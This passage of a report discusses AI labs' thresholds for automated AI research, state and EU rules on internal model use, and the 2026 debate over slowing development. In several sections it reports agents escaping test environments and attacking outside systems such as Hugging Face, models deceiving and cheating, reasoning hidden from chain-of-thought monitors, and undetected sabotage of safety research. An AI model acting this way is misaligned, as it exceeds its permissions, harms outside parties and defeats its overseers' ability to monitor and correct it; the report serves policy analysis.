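METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards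 thinking the models had not.

Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | Research faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| 26 October | First share prospectus | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
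| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold; no current model designated as over it |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it |

The last two positions are compatible because the system card concerns one model, while the second amendment bases its finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy allows a finding on that basis because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either expects or observes.

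A good reason to count expectations is that a model's benchmark scores reflect research that finished months earlier, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. In its 2 November amendment, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards.

Forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Zinner points out that the filing does not name specific models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were also among the evidence METR could not publish. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

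Four days before the second amendment, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable reading, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm it. METR's main estimate of the acceleration was a factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Even if METR chose the right models and method, the chance that the true factor was above 2 is roughly even.

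The baseline is also unclear. The policy refers to the fastest extended progress "we've observed", which could mean progress at Anthropic or across the industry. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. If the policy means the whole industry, the published evidence would fall well short of a doubling.

The standard for attributing the doubling to AI is lower, since automation need only plausibly account for a substantial part of it. METR's guess of about 80% would easily meet that standard, and even Tadepalli's lower estimate might. The dispute is therefore mostly about the size of the acceleration and what to compare it with.

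### Outside review of the decision

Anthropic has let outsiders review its reports on varying terms. In October, METR reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had far more access for its later assessment of acceleration, but much less freedom to publish its evidence.

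The policy sets stricter terms for a full external review, which Anthropic must hold when a risk report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the report's redactions prevent readers from properly assessing it. Reviewers must see the report with only legally necessary redactions, and they may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. They must also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

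This rule applies to models, but Anthropic's November decision concerned its overall pace and models it had not yet built. So it is unclear whether the decision makes a full review compulsory for the next report, due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic could avoid the question by holding a full review anyway.

The policy may also change. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, Anthropic said in the 2 November amendment that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. The company was considering a policy change to preserve human control. Such a change could add a firm limit that the current threshold lacks. Mowshowitz expects labs to rewrite or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and wants them to follow their rules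 even when that seems unnecessary.

### The lines at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI set two levels for AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Google DeepMind set two comparable levels in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company and level | Test | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
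| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model leads to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Security against criminal groups and insiders |
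| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security against most operations by capable states |

OpenAI's High level is based on how much models help individual researchers, while Anthropic's second case is based on how much AI progress accelerates. A company could therefore be well past the High level while its models were improving only slightly faster than before. OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had built an "intern" does not settle whether it had reached the High level. That level refers to a mid-career engineer, who can do much more without guidance than an intern.

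OpenAI's Critical level requires roughly a fivefold acceleration, compared with a doubling in Anthropic's test, but reaching it has much stronger consequences. By the speed test alone, a company progressing at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic would be well short of Critical and could continue. Anthropic's threshold gives an earlier signal but allows the company to continue after crossing it.

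Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no numerical threshold, so the company has more discretion in deciding when it applies. The company's head has credited AI with speeding up the lab's work, but that alone does not show that the speedup is substantial. Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced research levels. This matters because a research model can do harm inside the company before it has any outside users.

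Most of the required responses concern security. Preventing theft of a model is useful if the model can speed up a rival's research, but it doesn't address errors or misbehaviour by the company's own agents or give governments more time to respond to faster progress.

### What companies could measure and report

The thresholds rely on measurements that each company chooses for itself. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics that companies could track more consistently. They cover how much research AI does, how fast AI progresses, and how well people oversee the work.

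| Metric | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether agents influence choices such as what to train or release |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether people still do the research or mostly review it |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many errors got past the checks |
| AI subversion incidents | How often agents work against their developer's controls |
| Researcher headcount and capital share of spending | Whether computing is replacing staff |
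| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to each kind of work |
| AI permission lists | What agents may do without asking |

Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. If a lab doubles the hours its staff spend on review while agents produce four times as much work that needs checking, the gap widens even though oversight has increased. A lab that published only its review hours would appear to be improving.

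For this reason, they recommend using the metrics together. If agents took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in their work, the combination would be more worrying than either trend alone. Companies should also track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, because an overall figure for acceleration would hide any difference between the two.

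Some metrics are much easier to collect than others. A company already knows its headcount and spending, and it could easily list its agents' permissions. Counting the errors that went unnoticed takes more effort, since someone has to re-examine finished work. Companies may therefore publish the easy metrics first and neglect the ones most informative about safety.

The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since March cover parts of this list, including agents' share of the work and the share of research compute used for safety. But each company defines its own measures, so readers can't compare their figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. This would protect trade secrets, but a total for a handful of companies could hide one company's unusually fast progress.

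### California's rules for internal use

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is unusual in explicitly covering models that a company uses only internally. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see the summaries.

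The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through certain routes. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control, but not faster research. A company could describe in a summary how much its research has sped up, but the law does not require it to report a doubling in speed.

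SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below this threshold. Such a model could do a large share of a lab's research without being subject to the duties on internal use. The threshold made more sense when capability depended more closely on the size of the training run.

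Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer can also count, but only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An agent that quietly corrupted a training dataset might not meet any of these definitions.

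### The European research exemption

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to assess and reduce that risk. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider, and lets them set their own levels of acceptable risk.

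The main difficulty is when the Act begins to apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. According to an introductory passage, obligations for models should also not cover purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

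A research agent that helps build a commercial model is arguably essential to that product, because the company might not have built the same model without the agent. The company could reply that "essential" refers to software that runs the product, not to every tool used to develop it. If regulators agree, the company could use an unreleased model for years without meeting the obligations that apply to released ones.

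The Commission may soon have to take a position. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after agents from both companies escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers consider such tests exempt as research. Others could argue that an attack on real servers is no longer confined to a laboratory. But the Act's definition of real-world testing assumes that a company tests deliberately, which doesn't fit an accidental escape.

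The answer may also differ between models in the same incident. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. The exemption for work before release is therefore harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the unreleased prototype that did most of the hacking, so the legal case could be stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol even though it played a smaller part.

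Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Restricting sales would put little direct pressure on a company that never intends to sell the model.

### Voluntary access in the United States

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing system. But the government has also had labs restrict access to some models. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, and that an earlier directive led Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns about cyberattacks.

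These interventions concerned who outside the companies could use the models. A check before release would not cover a model that has no release date. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, although it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Such a model could help build several successors before the government tested any of them.

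### What no rule yet covers

None of these laws or frameworks limits how fast a company may automate its research. None requires a company to get independent approval before giving agents a larger role, or to tell the public when its progress has doubled. Anthropic's November disclosure came in a share prospectus, where securities law requires companies to describe important risks to investors. A private company that made the same finding internally would not have to file a prospectus.

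OpenAI has called for mandatory tracking of progress towards recursive self-improvement. This could close part of the gap if companies had to use common definitions and let outsiders check the results. To be useful, the tracking would have to cover a company's whole research operation. Most existing rules apply to individual models above a certain size or close to release, but a lab can also speed up its research by running more copies of an old model, giving them wider permissions or connecting them to more chips.

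A reporting rule would also need to specify what happens when the reported numbers change. A regulator that learned a company's progress had tripled could do little with this earlier warning if it had no power to demand better safeguards or a delay.

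## The dispute over slowing automated research

No law limits the pace of automation, so the companies largely set it themselves. During 2026, some of their leaders began to call that pace too fast. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that Fortune (2026) describes as a request for the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Two of the signatories wrote essays in September: OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote *An Alien Mind*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

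Critics of the July statement complained of naivety about China and of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, they also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

### Going on with safeguards

One argument against slowing down is that a lab that stops alone achieves little. Anthropic wrote in June that any lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front. Amodei extends the argument to countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

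Supporters of continuing also expect capable agents to do safety work on a scale that people cannot match. Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. In his view, defenders have a short time to secure critical systems with the best models available, and will later need aligned AI to counter rogue agents in real time.

The first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security effort, partly support this. Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities, far more than people would have found in that time. But repairing them then became the bottleneck, and a model that finds still more flaws would not remove it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, also considers the argument circular, since its remedy for dangerous AI is more powerful AI. The argument works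 only if people can trust the defending models.

The US administration is closer to this position than to any other. In September, it announced a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, and the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

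### Slowing down

Pachocki does not think the need for defences justifies a race. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His main evidence is the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

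Pachocki gives three causes for the decline. Agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI often has to supervise. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any. Pachocki reports this decline even though his company would benefit from playing it down. He nevertheless says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

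The acceleration since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face influenced Amodei's view. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers no calculation to support this. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. Today's models cheat and deceive in ways that researchers can study, and he believes another year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

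Faster research also leaves less time to correct mistakes. At OpenAI, about ten weeks passed between the agents' first break-in attempt in May and the shutdown in July. A lab that produces a new model every six months can find a problem like this before the next model is ready, but if it produces one every five weeks, the flawed model may already have helped build two successors by then.

### Stopping

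The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström argues that the driver should stop, because slowing to 50 does not help much if the edge is not visible. The comparison assumes that the fog will not lift, whereas Amodei's case for slowing depends on researchers using the extra time to understand the dangers better.

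Mowshowitz takes METR's assessment to mean that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He expects it to go badly at that speed and probably kill everyone, and points out that the labs could choose to stop or others could stop them. He allows that the estimates may be wrong or progress may hit a bottleneck. In a later post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

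The companies' own admissions partly support this complaint. OpenAI says it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and Anthropic says it has no plan for safely letting Claude build its successors without substantial human oversight. This doesn't show that control is impossible, but people who want the research stopped think a lab should have to demonstrate control before it goes further.

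The AI Futures Project has a more detailed plan. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, while Amodei hopes to achieve a lot with one or two years.

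### The sceptical case

A sceptic can reject the premise that research will automate itself. On this view, people will keep making the important decisions, and ordinary oversight will be enough. Anthropic thinks this future is unlikely but could come about if AI's research judgement stopped improving, or if chips, electricity or the connections between chips ran short. Governments and societies would then have more time to adapt than in any other future Anthropic considers.

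The evidence for partial automation is fairly good so far. Whole research papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues received clear rejections, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Ordinary oversight may fail even if automation stays partial. OpenAI's staff were still setting its research priorities when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A sceptic could reply that this was a security failure with a familiar remedy, such as a sandbox without an internet connection. Better sandboxing would address break-ins, but it would not catch a wrong result that is then used in training the next model.

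### Whether agents can do the alignment research

Much of the dispute depends on whether agents can speed up alignment research as easily as capability research. If they can, faster automation would also speed up the work that addresses its risks. Pachocki thinks the two kinds of research are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and chain-of-thought monitoring both grew out of general progress in AI. He also doubts that, without help from more powerful AI, people will soon understand how models generalise from their training.

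Amodei, by contrast, calls today's models an almost endless source of insight. If he is right, researchers could stop training stronger models for a year and still have plenty of useful alignment work to do. On Pachocki's view, they might not have some of the tools they need until training resumed.

Lifland calls the companies' plans for automated safety research "nebulous" and does not expect them to produce confidence in an aligned superintelligence within a year or two. The experiments support more limited optimism. Anthropic's agents far outperformed people on an alignment problem with a clear score, but the one method the team adapted to a production model barely helped. In a separate study, human auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged safety research from honest work.

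Pachocki says the hardest part of alignment is getting models to hold human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. An agent cannot easily optimise a score for this, because every test is a form of supervision. He also says current training improves easily measured abilities faster than others. This suggests that agents will speed up capability research first, since more of it can be scored reliably.

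### How long human judgement will be needed

Anthropic suspects that AI will eventually acquire research taste, as it learned to explain why a joke is funny, solve linguistic riddles and understand what other people believe. Those examples are weak evidence because Anthropic picked skills that models had already learned. The company's next-step test shows models improving at short-term research decisions, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied made poor decisions over a whole project. Tests of long projects are therefore the better guide to whether models are acquiring taste.

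People could lose much of their control even if they remain necessary. In the future that Anthropic considers most likely, people keep setting directions while a 100-person organisation does the work of 10,000 to 100,000 people. Each person, working 2,000 hours a year, would then have 2 to 20 hours to direct and check the amount of work one person now does in a year.

### Proposals for setting the pace

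Amodei has moved from general appeals to specific rules. In June, he called for mandatory testing for several risks, including automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. The main proposals from companies, governments and outside groups would require different things:

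| Proposal | What it would require | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each lab | Access like an employee's and freedom to report problems | Under way at Anthropic; OpenAI has promised the same |
| A wait before new models help to improve their successors | Rules on which models and research count, and records of their use | 14 days at Anthropic; Amodei wants 60 to 90 days in law |
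| A common limit on pretraining loss | A measure that works across labs and a safety milestone for going further | Proposal from Pachocki |
| Mandatory safety bars for continued development | Enforcement by auditors, government agencies or international bodies | Proposal from Pachocki |
| The White House accord | Internal controls, independent audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
| An international slowdown | An agreement with China and a way to check compliance | Proposal from the AI Futures Project |

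The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord's audits and controls could make development safer, but they would slow it only if developers had to wait for the audit results.

### Checking that others have slowed down

Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Amodei later said that pausing is undesirable, which seems somewhat inconsistent with that position, although he may have meant a longer or less coordinated pause.

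Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified agreements on other complex technologies, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but building the inspection systems and the trust took decades.

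Automated research may be even harder to detect than a large training run. Agents can run on the same chips that serve customers, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. A new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents could reduce misunderstandings, but it would not give either country this information.

Evaluators inside companies could do some of the checking. In *Pacing the frontier*, Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising to follow Anthropic in giving evaluators "employee-like access". The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show the limits of such access. Evaluators could get around this problem by publishing only whether a company had kept to an agreed limit, as long as the other companies trusted their judgement.

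Someone would also have to enforce the limit. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei accepts that companies need government support for some kinds of coordination, which would otherwise face legal obstacles.

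### Whether the effort moves elsewhere

A limit on one part of AI development may simply push work into another. This is the main difficulty with Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposes comparing models by log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. For a text of *N* tokens, where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *pᵢ*

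A lower figure means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a set figure until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's figure has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before that. At the new rate, OpenAI would go from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks instead of 11 months.

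The same limit would mean different things at different companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two equally good models each have a loss of 1.4 per word, the one that uses 2 tokens per word has a loss of 0.70 per token, while the one that uses 1.75 has a loss of 0.80. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to test on the same text, and OpenAI currently uses text from its own codebase.

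Reinforcement learning is a bigger loophole, because it comes after pretraining and doesn't change pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on pretraining loss would have allowed that entire gain. Anthropic has warned that such a limit would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that labs could use the waiting period to find better training methods.

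OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra models in August had a similar effect, since most of the computing power the restrictions freed went to other models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a loss limit is worthwhile alongside other measures, but that it could be gamed and is weaker than other pacing proposals (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). A limit on all the computing power used for AI research would be harder to get around, but inspectors would have to check much more.

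### Anthropic's waiting period

Anthropic's speed limit applies to the use of new models rather than their training. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It may lengthen the wait later, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

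A 14-day wait sets a lab back by much less than 14 days, because the older models keep working. If the new model would make research 1.2 times as fast, the lab loses about 2.3 days of work at the new speed, or 15 days if the wait is 90 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the losses would be 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore slows a lab most when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when runaway progress is most likely.

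Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that reaching a dangerous level of capability would take six more generations of Claude. With a 1.2-fold gain each time, six 14-day waits would delay that point by about two weeks, and six 90-day waits by about three months. Both delays are far shorter than the year or two Amodei wants for alignment research. The waits could still help by letting Anthropic study each new model and use it for safety research before using it to develop its successor.
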